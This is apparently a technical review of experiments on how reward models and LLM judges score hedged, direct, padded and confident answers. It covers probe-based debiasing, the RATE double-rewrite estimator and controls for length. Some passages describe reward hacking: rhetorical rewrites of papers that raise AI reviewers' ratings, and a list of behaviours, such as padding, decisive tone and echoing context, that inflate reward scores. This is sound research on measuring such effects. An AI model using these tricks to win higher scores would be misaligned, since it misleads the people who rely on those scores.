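If a reward model represents hedging in a simple way, developers can remove much of the penalty without retraining. Fein and colleagues did this with a linear probe, a direction in the network's internal state that corresponds to a feature of the text.

A reward model computes its score from a long list of numbers, $h$, that represents the prompt and answer at the last token. The researchers averaged $h$ over hedged answers, averaged it over direct ones, and took the difference. After scaling to length 1, this difference gives a direction $u$ that points from direct answers towards hedged ones. They then removed that direction from every answer before computing its score:

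$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

Suppose the final score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, with weights $w$. The direction $u$ contributes $(u \cdot h)(w \cdot u)$ to that score. If $u \cdot h$ is 3 for a hedged answer and 1 for its direct counterpart, and $w \cdot u$ is −0.8, the contributions are −2.4 and −0.8. This direction lowers the hedged answer's score by 1.6 points relative to the direct one, and removing it eliminates that difference. Any penalty from other directions remains.

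Little of the penalty remained. Accuracy losses had ranged from 9.4 to 30.6 points and now ranged from −3.6 to 1.8, where a negative loss means that hedging the correct answer slightly improved accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

The altered models also distinguished better between deserved and undeserved confidence. When a model had originally ranked the direct answers correctly, it still scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one 55.5–76.5% of the time. When it had ranked them incorrectly, it now scored the hedged version higher in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The original models had mostly scored direct answers higher in both situations, so a strong general bias against hedging had masked this distinction.

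A probe built from one phrase could detect only that phrase. To check this, the researchers took RewardBench 2 answers on which the original and altered models disagreed and had GPT-5.1 rate how uncertain each one sounded. The answers that the altered models preferred were rated as more uncertain, so the direction captures more than the phrase "I'm not entirely sure". It is still unknown whether it would also capture "As an AI I have no personal views".

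### Changing a number instead of adding words

Adding a confidence score instead of a hedge keeps the compared answers nearly equal in length. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added "Confidence:" and a number to the end of answers from RewardBench, an earlier version of the same benchmark. One copy of each answer got a random whole number from 7 to 10, and the other got one from 0 to 3. The prompt explained the scale. For example, one answer to "How do I detail a car?" ends with a confidence of 2.

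Every reward model tested tended to prefer the higher number, though to varying degrees, whether the benchmark marks the answer as good or bad. The preference weakened but did not disappear when the researchers removed the instruction about confidence. Length can't explain this result, since both copies contain the same words. The benchmark also includes ordinary chatbot requests with no single correct answer, so the preference for confidence isn't limited to quizzes.

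A preference for particular numbers could still play some role. Fein and colleagues noticed such preferences in some models, so they used "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers. They then measured whether models preferred higher confidence levels when they had picked the right answer. The correlations ranged from 0.001 for DeBERTa to 0.350 for Skywork-Llama-8B, so the preferred level was at best a weak guide to correctness. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing directions associated with the three levels raised the correlation from 0.182 to 0.386.

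Leng and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence in these studies that the way a reward model scores expressed confidence affects chatbots trained on its scores. They trained an existing reward model further to score high confidence above low confidence on good answers, and the reverse on bad ones. They then used the same prompts to train one chatbot with the original reward model and another with the corrected one. On a set of common-sense questions, the average gap between the chatbot's stated confidence and its accuracy was 22.2 percentage points with the original reward model and 12.1 with the corrected one. Accuracy was almost the same, at 77.5% and 77.1%.

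### Hedged image descriptions that scored higher

Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, published the result that points the other way. They wanted to know whether LLM judges reward style when grading for hallucination, which here means describing things that aren't in an image. They started with 96 answers to questions about images, written by a small model called LLaVA-1.5-7B, and used fixed rules to make three changes:

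- Eight substitution rules added hedges, for example by changing "there is" to "there appears to be".
- A set opening, "Based on the visual information in the image," went in front of any answer that didn't already start in a similar way.
- One of five stock sentences went at the end.

Three recent LLM judges then graded both versions with the usual prompts.

| Judge | Original score | Altered score | Reported gain | Answers flagged as hallucinated, before and after |
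|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 0.20 | 54, 51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 0.17 | 60, 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 0.17 | 61, 58 |

All three gains are statistically significant, and each is about 8% of the original score. The number of flagged answers changes by only one to three out of 96, and the paper doesn't mark these changes as significant.

It is hard to know how much of the gain came from hedging. In the paper's example, the original answer is "No one is sitting on the bench. It is empty." The altered version has 34 words instead of 10. Changing "is" to "appears to be" twice accounts for only four of the 24 added words. The opening adds eight, and the closing sentence, "The image captures this moment with clarity, allowing for a detailed observation", adds twelve. That closing sentence hardly expresses doubt, and a judge might even take it as a sign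 that the description is reliable. An answer that matched none of the eight substitution rules would receive the extra text without any hedge.

The researchers also examined VLFeedback, a set of preference pairs about images that another LLM judge, GPT-4V, had rated. They kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 15% in word count. The preferred answers contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48. The share of answers with at least one hedge differed much less (60.6% against 55.5%), so most of the difference in total hedges came from answers with several.

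Answers matched on length can still differ in content. The count includes forms of "suggest" and "indicate", which often introduce an extra inference, as in "suggesting that it is a sunny day", and a judge could prefer an answer because of that inference. But leaving out both verbs only lowers the ratio to 1.44, so they are not the main source of the difference.

Another comparison suggests that the extra hedging in preferred answers came more from GPT-4V's ratings than from the answers it had to choose from. The researchers relabelled pairs from the same collection with their own measure of how well an answer's content matched the image. The measure uses the network's internal features and is meant to ignore style. Under those labels, preferred answers had only 1.02 times as many hedges as rejected ones.

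Training then made the hedging more frequent. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the pairs rated by GPT-4V using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Across three sets of test prompts, the total number of hedges rose about 2.3-fold, from 1,874 to 4,263, though longer answers could account for some of the increase. On one set, the share of answers with a hedge rose from 11% to 55%. The share of answers with hallucinations fell somewhat on one benchmark, from 35.6% to 32.7%, so training on the ratings was useful even though it also increased hedging.

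### Why the results point in opposite directions

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Test | What gave the scores | Wording | Material | Effect of hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | One reward model | "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and similar | Capital cities | Lower scores |
| EMBER | Five LLM judges | "I'm not sure, but" and similar | Factual questions and instructions | Mostly lower scores |
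| Fein and colleagues | Five reward models | "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" | Multiple-choice questions | Mostly lower scores |
| Leng and colleagues | Several reward models | A low confidence number | General chatbot prompts | Lower scores |
| Liang and colleagues | Three LLM judges | "appears to be", with other added text | Questions about images | Higher scores |

The difference between reward models and LLM judges can't explain the pattern by itself, because EMBER also used LLM judges and mostly found a penalty. Newer judges might penalise expressions of doubt less than the 2023 and 2024 models that EMBER tested. Among those older judges, the more capable ones tended to be less affected by such wording. But GPT-4V belongs to the same generation, and its ratings favoured hedged image descriptions.

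Wording is a more promising explanation. A speaker who says "I'm not sure" is admitting doubt, while "appears to be" is a normal way to describe what one sees. The strength of the doubt may matter more than the use of the first person. In the reliance experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on "I believe it's" 64% of the time and "It is likely it's" 68% of the time, but on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and "It's not entirely clear, maybe it's" only 4% of the time each. Reliance was the same with and without "I" for the phrases expressing strong doubt, and nearly the same for the milder ones. However, these figures come from people, and nobody has published the matching reward scores for each phrase.

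The grading task probably matters too. A judge with an answer key has to decide whether an answer matches the reference, and a hedge can look like a failure to commit. When the task is to catch hallucinations, a hedge makes a false claim less false. The three judges flagged 56–64% of the original image descriptions as hallucinated, so many of the inserted hedges must have softened claims that the judges thought were wrong. Under the ranking that Fein and colleagues propose, a hedged wrong answer should score higher than a direct wrong answer, so some of the gain could be deserved. Separate results for accurate and inaccurate descriptions would help show how much.

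That explanation is limited, because many of the EMBER answers were wrong too, and hedging them made most judges more likely to reject them. But those judges could only call an answer correct or incorrect, so they couldn't give partial credit for caution.

Images may also have a separate effect. Someone looking at a photograph often can't tell whether a bench is wet or a person is smiling, so a careful description will contain some hedges. A judge that has learned to associate "appears to be" with careful descriptions might reward the phrase even when the fact is obvious. This is a guess, because no one has put the same hedges into comparable answers about text and images.

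The simplest explanation is that the text added around the hedges caused most of the effect. The length-matched pairs count against this, since the preferred answers had more hedges without being much longer. But neither result isolates the effect of adding a hedge to an otherwise unchanged answer, because the pairs show only a correlation between hedging and GPT-4V's ratings, and the experiment on 96 answers tested several edits together.

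A small experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could score three versions of the same 96 image descriptions, one with only the hedges, one with only the opening and one with only the closing sentence. They could then replace "appears to be" with "I'm not sure, but" and score both wordings with LLM judges and a reward model that accepts images. If the mild hedge still raised scores and the strong one lowered them, wording would be the likely cause. If the mild hedge had no effect on its own, the apparent conflict would mostly disappear.

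### From factual doubt to moral verdicts

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a hedge on a moral verdict. A hedge on a factual answer, such as the capital of Mauritania, indicates how likely the answer is to be wrong, and the reader can check it. But "I'm not entirely sure, but I think slavery was wrong" suggests that the speaker has doubts about slavery. A reward model might penalize that much more severely than doubt about a city, or it might reward the phrase as modesty on a moral subject. A penalty measured on arithmetic questions doesn't show which is more likely.

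The tests also cover only epistemic markers and close equivalents such as confidence scores. None of them isolates a caveat, a disclaimer or a both-sides framing. A reward model that lowers the score for "I'm not sure" could still raise it for "As an AI I have no personal views".

The size of the effect may not carry over either. The seven-word prefix from Fein and colleagues would make up only about a tenth of the text if added to the 62-word answer about slavery, and the other sentences would make the speaker's position clear.

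The method should transfer more easily than the results, because the disclaimer and both-sides openings from the slavery example can be added before almost any one-sentence verdict.

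## Rewriting whole answers and cancelling the rewriter's other changes

Inserting a fixed phrase tests one hedge in one place, but chatbots usually spread their hedging through an answer. A reply about slavery might open with a disclaimer, use "generally" in the second sentence, mention slavery's defenders in the fourth and finish by calling the subject complex. Deleting those hedges one at a time leaves awkward gaps, and no single phrase can reproduce them in a direct answer. A fair comparison requires rewriting the whole answer, and with thousands of answers, a language model has to do it.

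Language models usually change more than a researcher asks them to. Reber and colleagues, who developed RATE, told GPT-4o to adjust one attribute of each text and change nothing else, but it also corrected misspellings nearly every time. In one sample, a chatbot had replied that it wasn't sure what "task rabbit" meant, and GPT-4o was told to make the reply's sentiment positive. The rewrite opened with "Certainly!" and explained that Task Rabbit is a service for finding help with tasks. The reward model scored the rewrite higher, but the rewrite also answered the user instead of asking for clarification, which could explain the higher score even if the reward model has no preference for positive sentiment.

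A model that adds or removes hedges will probably make other changes too. It may soften a blunt tone or split a paragraph into lists of points for and against. RATE allows these changes, then rewrites the new text to reverse the requested change, so that both texts in the comparison have passed through the same rewriter.

### The effects worth estimating

To use RATE, a researcher collects prompts and answers and labels each answer as hedged or direct. Each answer has two imagined versions, $Y(1)$ with hedging and $Y(0)$ without, which match in every other respect. In this notation, the average treatment effect is

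$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[r(X, Y(1)) - r(X, Y(0))\right]$$

Here $X$ is the prompt and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. The collection contains only one of the two versions of each answer, so the researcher has to estimate the other version's score.

The effect can also be averaged over only the answers that already contain hedges (the ATT, for "treated") or only those that don't (the ATU, for "untreated"). If a collection has 300 hedged answers with an average effect of 0.1 and 700 unhedged ones with an average effect of 0.4, the overall effect is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.31.

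The effect on unhedged answers is what matters for whether training would push a direct chatbot towards hedging. Reber and colleagues see no reason to expect it to match the effect on hedged answers, and the two-way edits by He and colleagues suggest that it often won't.

### From one rewrite to two

The naive estimator, which includes the effect of anything correlated with hedging, subtracts the average score of the direct answers from the average score of the hedged ones:

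$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} r(x_i, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} r(x_i, y_i)$$

The label $w_i$ is 1 for a hedged answer and 0 for a direct one, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of each.

The other two estimators compare versions of the same answer. Let $H(y)$ be a rewrite of answer $y$ that adds hedging and $D(y)$ a rewrite that removes it. Leaving out the prompt for brevity, the differences for one answer are:

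| Original answer | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate (RATE) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $r(H(y)) - r(y)$ | $r(H(y)) - r(D(H(y)))$ |
| Hedged | $r(y) - r(D(y))$ | $r(H(D(y))) - r(D(y))$ |

Averaging separately over the direct and the hedged originals estimates the effect on each kind of answer. The overall effect is the average of the two estimates, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

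An example with invented scores shows why the second rewrite helps. It starts with a blunt answer that contains a misspelling.

| Stage | Text | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct original | "Slavery was wrong. It treated people as proprety and nobody agreed to it." | 13 | 2.0 |
| Hedged rewrite | "People have often taken different views of this question, but slavery was wrong. It treated people as property, and the people it enslaved did not agree to it." | 28 | 2.6 |
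| Rewritten back to direct | "Slavery was wrong. It treated people as property, and the people it enslaved did not agree to it." | 18 | 2.4 |

The single-rewrite estimate is 2.6 − 2.0, or +0.6, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a 65% chance that the hedged answer wins. The RATE estimate is 2.6 − 2.4, or +0.2, which gives a 55% chance. The 0.4 difference between the estimates came from correcting the spelling and smoothing the second sentence. Both rewrites have those improvements, so they cancel when RATE subtracts one score from the other.

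RATE never uses the score of the original text. If the original is hedged, the rewriter removes the hedges and then writes new ones, which may be of a different kind. For example, it could replace a caveat about slavery's different forms with a both-sides framing. The estimate therefore applies to the rewriter's hedges, and a developer who wants to know about a particular chatbot's hedges should check that they are similar to the rewriter's.

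### What the method assumes

Double rewriting correctly estimates the effect of hedging on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. If it corrects 90% of misspellings when it adds hedges, it must also correct 90% when it removes them, though it needn't make the same change every time. The second is that the features it changes by accident add to the score without interacting with the hedge. Correct spelling, for example, must raise the score as much in a hedged answer as in a direct one.

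The second assumption lets us split the score into two parts:

$$r = f(W, Z) + g(\xi)$$

$W$ is 1 if the answer is hedged and 0 if it is direct. $Z$ stands for features that the rewriter never alters, such as the topic, and $\xi$ for those it may alter by accident, such as spelling. Suppose a direct original has accidental features $\xi$, which become $\xi'$ after the first rewrite and $\xi''$ after the second. The two estimates are then

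$$\text{single} = f(1, Z) - f(0, Z) + g(\xi') - g(\xi)$$

$$\text{double} = f(1, Z) - f(0, Z) + g(\xi') - g(\xi'')$$

The effect of the hedge is $f(1, Z) - f(0, Z)$. Under the first assumption, $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ have the same distribution, so the last two terms of the double-rewrite estimate cancel on average. The corresponding terms in the single-rewrite estimate don't cancel on average, and they add 0.4 in the invented example.

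Reber and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, RATE's estimates of all three effects are unbiased, meaning correct on average. The typical error also shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so four times as many answers would halve it. The proof requires that scores stay within some limit and that the answers are independent samples from a population containing both hedged and direct ones. Reber and colleagues call the two assumptions "merely sufficient". Their theorem shows that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate, but a researcher still has to check whether the assumptions are reasonable for hedging.

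The second assumption would fail if hedges changed the score more in some styles than in others. Suppose "perhaps" raises the score of a blunt answer by 0.5 but that of a polite answer by only 0.1. If the rewriter makes every answer polite, RATE will estimate the effect at 0.1, even though it is 0.5 in the blunt originals. This matters less for answers by chatbots that already write like the rewriter.

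The first assumption also requires the second rewrite to add no further polish. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a second rewrite can still raise scores. Language models rewrote 120 machine-learning papers to present them more favourably, and five LLM judges reviewed the results. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the rewriter and ordinary review instructions, the first rewrite raised the average rating by 0.29 points on a scale that runs up to 10. The second brought the total gain to 0.41 points, and the third added little. RATE's instructions call for much smaller changes, so its second rewrite should add less.

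If the second rewrite does add polish, the bias depends on the original answer. Suppose the extra polish raises the score by 0.1. RATE's estimate of the effect of hedging is then 0.1 too low for direct originals, because the twice-rewritten answer is the direct one, and 0.1 too high for hedged originals, because the twice-rewritten answer is the hedged one. These errors cancel in the overall average if half the originals are hedged, but the effects for hedged and direct originals would appear to differ by 0.2 even if they were equal.

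Another design, which Li and colleagues used in their main experiment, avoids this imbalance by rewriting each original twice, in opposite directions, and comparing the two rewrites. More assertive claims of novelty raised ratings by 0.19 on average, and more cautious ones lowered them by 0.35. More formal technical language raised ratings by 0.14, but plainer language also raised them, by 0.03. Testing only the plainer version would have suggested that it helped slightly, but the formal rewrites scored 0.11 higher than the plainer ones.

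For hedging, the same design would compare a more hedged and a more direct version of one answer. It works best when the original is moderately hedged, because a fully direct answer has no hedges for the rewriter to remove. The lower ratings for cautious novelty claims aren't good evidence about reward models, since they come from LLM judges reviewing scientific papers. The rewriters could also change the emphasis throughout each paper.

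### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues checked RATE on cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have almost no effect on its score. They added misspellings only to the reviews that started with a vowel and scored all the reviews with an open reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1.

One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite began with "Great", corrected all the misspellings and scored −5.6. The second rewrite began "It was great" and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would imply that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Across the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the researchers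 misspelled more words, but RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

Another test used a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a small language model, as a mock reward model. The classifier scores how positive a text is, so length should hardly affect the result. The researchers estimated the effect of length while changing the mix of about 9,000 film reviews in steps. At first, long and short reviews were equally common among positive and negative ones. By the end, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate changed sharply as the correlation between length and sentiment grew, and the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero. RATE's estimate again stayed near zero.

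A third test measured how helpfulness affects the scores of a reward model called ArmoRM. The true effect was unknown, but it shouldn't depend on whether the helpful answers in the sample were also complex. As the researchers strengthened the correlation between helpfulness and complexity across 5,148 answers, the naive estimate rose and both rewriting estimates stayed fairly constant, with RATE the steadier of the two.

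For several leading reward models tested on unaltered data, the naive method estimated much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Bharadwaj and colleagues later used double rewriting to build their test pairs for vagueness and four other features.

All three validation tests planted a correlation in the original answers, a kind of problem that rewriting handles well. GPT-4o corrects misspellings whether it adds an opening vowel or removes one. None of the tests planted a side effect that depends on the direction of the rewrite.

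### Cost and failed rewrites

Rewriting each answer twice is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, or roughly a quarter of a cent per review. Long chatbot answers would cost more, and checking the rewrites takes extra time.

Some texts don't meaningfully have the attribute. When GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the twice-rewritten question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Changing the hedging in answers without a conclusion will cause similar trouble. A reading list on abolition has no verdict to hedge, and a model can make an evasive answer direct only by inventing a verdict. A researcher should remove such answers before rewriting. Reber and colleagues also found that GPT-4o often answered texts phrased as questions instead of rewriting them, until they told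 it not to.

Information lost in the first rewrite may not come back in the second. In one of the paper's samples, GPT-4o made a summary of treatment options for anxiety less helpful, then tried to make the result more helpful. The first rewrite was "There are pills and talking." The second responded to that sentence by asking what the user needed help with. The original scored 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of helpfulness is therefore +0.117 (original minus first rewrite), while the double-rewrite estimate is −0.007 (second rewrite minus first). The double-rewrite estimate is clearly wrong for this text because the second rewrite wasn't a helpful summary. A rewriter that removes a detailed caveat could likewise add back only a vague one, so hedged originals need a check that the final text is about as hedged as the original.

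### Why the length difference remains

Adding or removing caveats changes an answer's length, which breaks RATE's first assumption. In the invented example, the hedged rewrite has 28 words and the final direct version has 18. If the reward model adds 0.02 points for every word, regardless of what the word is, those ten extra words account for the entire RATE estimate of +0.2.

Starting from a hedged answer doesn't help. The rewriter shortens it first and lengthens it again afterwards, so the hedged text is still the longer of the two. If each word is worth $b$ points and the hedged and direct texts have average lengths $\ell_h$ and $\ell_d$, then RATE estimates

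$$\text{effect of the hedging itself} + b\,(\ell_h - \ell_d)$$

for both kinds of original. With a reward model that penalises length, $b$ is negative. At −0.02 per word, the ten extra words in the example would cancel a true effect of +0.2.

Part of the length difference is unavoidable, since a hedge has to contain some words. The problem is worse when the rewriter adds more than it needs to, such as an extra sentence about how attitudes to slavery changed. It also affects tone, layout and content. What matters is whether the second rewrite keeps or reverses each change:

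| Change made while adding a hedge | What the second rewrite does | Does RATE cancel it? | Does it show when comparing the original with the final text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a misspelling | Keeps the correction | Yes | Yes |
| Adds a fact about the cotton economy | Keeps the fact | Yes | Yes |
| Adds the same fact | Deletes it | No | No |
| Adds a sentence of caveats | Deletes it | No | No |

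Comparing the original texts with the twice-rewritten ones misses any change that the second rewrite reverses, as the last column shows. Reber and colleagues compared the scores of the two and found a shift, which showed that the rewriter had made lasting changes, but those are the changes RATE is designed to cancel. In the example, the original has 13 words and the final version has 18, so the comparison reveals the five words that stayed but not the ten that were added and then removed.

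Varying the mix of answers, as the validation tests do, wouldn't reliably detect the problem either. If the rewriter adds about ten words whenever it hedges an answer, RATE's estimate will contain the same error however closely length and hedging are correlated in the originals.

To check whether the double rewrite has balanced length, a researcher should count the words in the two texts whose scores RATE subtracts, for every pair, and report the average difference separately for hedged and direct originals. This is equivalent to running RATE with a mock reward model that returns the word count. An estimate of 10 would mean that the hedged texts are ten words longer on average. Other mock scores could count list items or rate politeness, and any clear difference from zero would show that the double rewrite has failed to balance that feature.

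It also helps to check whether the effect grows with the number of added words. If the average effect is +0.02 for pairs that differ by fewer than three words and +0.4 for pairs that differ by more than fifteen, length is a plausible cause. But longer hedges often express more doubt, which could also explain the pattern. Separating the two requires a length control in addition to RATE.

*VoirDire* (2026), which deals with LLM judges, treats such unintended changes as error terms in the difference between two versions. It recommends keeping them small relative to the intended change but doesn't require checks to remove them all. This standard can be hard to meet for hedging. If a hedge changes the score by only 0.2, a side effect of 0.1 is half as large.

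### Searching for preferences without naming them first

RATE measures an attribute that the researcher has already chosen. RewardExplainer, by He and colleagues, searches without a preset list for behaviours that raise a reward model's score. It trains a language model, the explainer, to read two answers and describe what the higher-scoring one does differently.

The explainer first learns to imitate descriptions written by GPT-4o. It then writes several descriptions for each of 4,000 pairs of answers, and another model makes the two-way edits for each description. A description passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. Further training with DPO steers the explainer towards descriptions that pass and away from ones that fail.

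For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, this training raised the share of one explainer's descriptions that passed both tests from 36% to 45%. For descriptions from GPT-4o, the share was 38%. A change of any size counts as a pass, so about 25% would pass both tests even if the edits moved scores up or down at random. The trained explainer does better than that, but a single pass is weak evidence for a particular preference.

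He and colleagues then looked for undesirable preferences in RM-Mistral-7B, using 50 pairs of answers. They kept a description only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 merged and filtered the remaining descriptions into six suspected ways of gaining a higher score:

- padding the answer with extra words
- using polished or technical language
- repeating the user's own context
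- broadening the answer beyond the question
- sounding more decisive
- adding "quantified uncertainty", meaning precise ranges or caveats that make an answer look more credible

According to He et al., adding quantified uncertainty should therefore raise the score, but they don't report the size of the effect or how many of the 50 pairs supported it. They kept only cases where the reward model's scores disagreed with people's judgements, so we also can't tell from their list how often RM-Mistral-7B gives higher scores to answers that express uncertainty in general.

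The same list includes sounding more decisive, so the result is hard to read as a general preference for hedging. Both findings could be true if the reward model favours answers that sound authoritative. It might then prefer "You *should* expect around 70% accuracy" to "You *can* expect", and also prefer an answer with a numerical confidence range, which is quite different from "I'm not sure".

Length could also explain the result. The tests use single rewrites, but requiring both edits to work protects against general polishing. If the editor improved the text each time, removing a behaviour would tend to raise the score, and the description would fail. This requirement doesn't control for length, because adding a behaviour lengthens the answer and removing it shortens it. The editing instructions ask for similar lengths, but in the example of quantified uncertainty the answer grows from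 6 words to 20. Padding is also on the list, so RM-Mistral-7B may have rewarded just the extra words.

A broader summary of the same reward model's preferences, based on 100 other pairs, has the same ambiguity. It includes a preference for answers that point out uncertainty, missing information or false premises before reaching a conclusion. Correcting a false premise is useful in itself and isn't a hedge, so this category combines hedging with better content. The summary also reports that the model "sometimes" favours an explicit confidence statement, again without an effect size.

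He and colleagues also trained RM-Mistral-7B to reject answers with the six behaviours. Its accuracy on a benchmark of tricks for gaining reward rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after the same amount of training on ordinary preference data. These figures cover all six behaviours together, so they don't show whether the preference for quantified uncertainty was real or whether the training removed it.

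An edit that adds no length would give a better test. In the example, the user expects about 70% accuracy and mentions a variation of about 2 percentage points. Changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You can expect 68–72% accuracy" expresses the uncertainty in five words instead of six, using only figures from the question. If the score still rose across many such pairs, extra length could not explain the increase.

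## Separating a preference for hedges from a preference for length

Even RATE's double rewriting leaves the hedged text longer than the direct one. The extra words can make a reward model that favours length appear to prefer hedging, or hide a real preference for hedging in one that penalises length.

### How reward models respond to length

Early reward models tended to favour longer answers. In 2023, Shen and colleagues proposed a way to separate length from quality in the score in *Loose Lips Sink Ships*. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) used ten common reward models to score concise, ordinary and detailed answers written by GPT-4. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. But detailed answers also contain more information, so a reward model that ignored length could produce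 the same ranking.

Reber and colleagues suspect that "length bias" may be mostly an artefact of naive comparisons, because RATE's estimates of the length effect are much smaller than those comparisons suggest. They print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of long answers to questions, with ArmoRM's scores for the original and both rewrites. If we compare each original with its first rewrite, the longer text scores higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. If we compare the two rewrites, as RATE does, the longer text scores higher in only five cases, and the average gain across all eight is 0.002.

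Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect, but one shows how the difference can arise. The original is an untidy list headed "Pros for ssd's". GPT-4o's longer version raised the score from 0.134 to 0.174, and shortening that version lowered it only to 0.163, so most of the gain remained. Tidier writing probably accounts for some of the remaining gain. However, the shortened text still explains points that the original only names, so it is probably longer than the original. RATE may then be comparing texts that differ less in length than those the naive method compares, which would also make its estimates smaller.

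Fein and colleagues tested length on grade-school mathematics problems, where a solution can get longer without becoming more correct. They had a small language model attempt each problem 100 times, then kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. If length doesn't affect a reward model's scores, it should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often before and after the expansion.

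None of the five reward models judged correctness independently of length. DeBERTa, the oldest, performed no better than chance with the concise solutions but usually chose the correct one when it was verbose. Several newer models, apparently overcorrected for the bias toward length, chose the correct solution less often when it was verbose.

The expanded solutions are about 306 words longer than the concise ones, while the both-sides opening in the slavery example adds nine words. If the penalty grows in proportion to length, the opening would incur about 3% of the penalty on the expanded solutions. But the penalty might not be proportional, and nine words of preamble could incur a larger penalty than nine words of extra working.

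A general measure of length bias can't show how much those nine words matter. Skywork-Llama-8B is one of the models that overcorrected, yet its scores on RewardBench 2 correlate positively with length (0.267). That figure pools answers to different prompts, whose scores aren't comparable, and the longer answers in the benchmark may also be better. A researcher who used this correlation to adjust a hedging test could correct in the wrong direction. It is safer to measure the effect of length on the answers used in the hedging test.

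### Hedges that add no words

The cleanest control is to add a hedge without changing the answer's length. For example, a researcher can replace "Slavery was wrong" with "Slavery seems wrong", which also has three words, and leave the rest of the 62-word answer as it is. This swap changes the tense, which is a minor drawback. Leng and colleagues kept the length the same by changing only a confidence number. Since reward models process tokens rather than words, the researcher should check that both versions have the same number of tokens.

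This works for many epistemic markers, but a disclaimer or both-sides framing needs its own clause. To shorten the 71-word both-sides version to 62 words, a writer has to cut nine words elsewhere. Dropping "separated parents from their children" saves five, and small trims can save the other four. But the hedged answer then gives one fewer reason than the direct answer, and the reward model may score it lower for that.

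Comparing existing answers of equal length can make hedging look worse than it would if the chatbot added caveats to what it already writes. If one of two 70-word answers uses 20 words for caveats, the other has 20 more words for reasons and facts, so the comparison measures the value of caveats relative to the content they replaced.

### Why padding is not neutral

Instead of shortening the hedged answer, a researcher can lengthen the direct one. The difficulty is finding words that affect only the length. Hu and colleagues explain why this is hard by splitting the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

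$$Q \propto D + H$$

$D$ is desirability, which doesn't depend on length and covers things like correctness, consistency and tone. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy. This is roughly how much of the answer a reader could not have predicted from the instruction. On this account, length raises an answer's perceived quality only by adding information.

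One experiment used GPT-4 to judge answers to 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot requests. Repeating GPT-4's original answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the repeated answers lost to the originals more often than they won. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost. Answers written to be detailed won 65.8% of the time, while concise ones won 16.0%. Human raters gave similar results, at 61.6% and 10.8%.

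The theory's weak point is that Hu and colleagues measured information but had no separate measure of desirability, so they could attribute any loss that information didn't explain to lower desirability. Their win rates also come from an LLM judge, and reward models may score the same padding differently. But whether or not the theory holds, padding changes an answer's quality as well as its length, because it either improves the answer by adding information or makes it worse to read.

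Each of these openings adds nine words to the direct verdict, the same number as the both-sides framing:

| Padding | Opening | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-in | "In answer to the question that you have asked, slavery was wrong." | Sounds stilted and repeats the user's context |
| Extra fact | "Slavery was wrong. It existed in many parts of the ancient world." | Adds information |
| Repetition | "Slavery was wrong. To state the same conclusion again, it was wrong." | Sounds redundant, or emphatic |

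The lead-in makes "wrong" the twelfth word, as in the both-sides version, so it also controls for the delay before the verdict. But He and colleagues suspect that RM-Mistral-7B favours answers that repeat the user's context, and with a reward model like that, the lead-in might raise the score for reasons unrelated to length.

More obviously empty padding has a different problem, which is that a reward model could penalise it for being strange. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether reward models change their rankings after harmless edits, includes an edit that appends "and true is true" or "and false is not true" five times. These words carry no information, but no chatbot would normally write them. The benchmark adds such strings to both answers in a pair, so the strangeness affects both. If a hedging test padded only the direct answer, any penalty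 for strangeness would apply to that answer alone.

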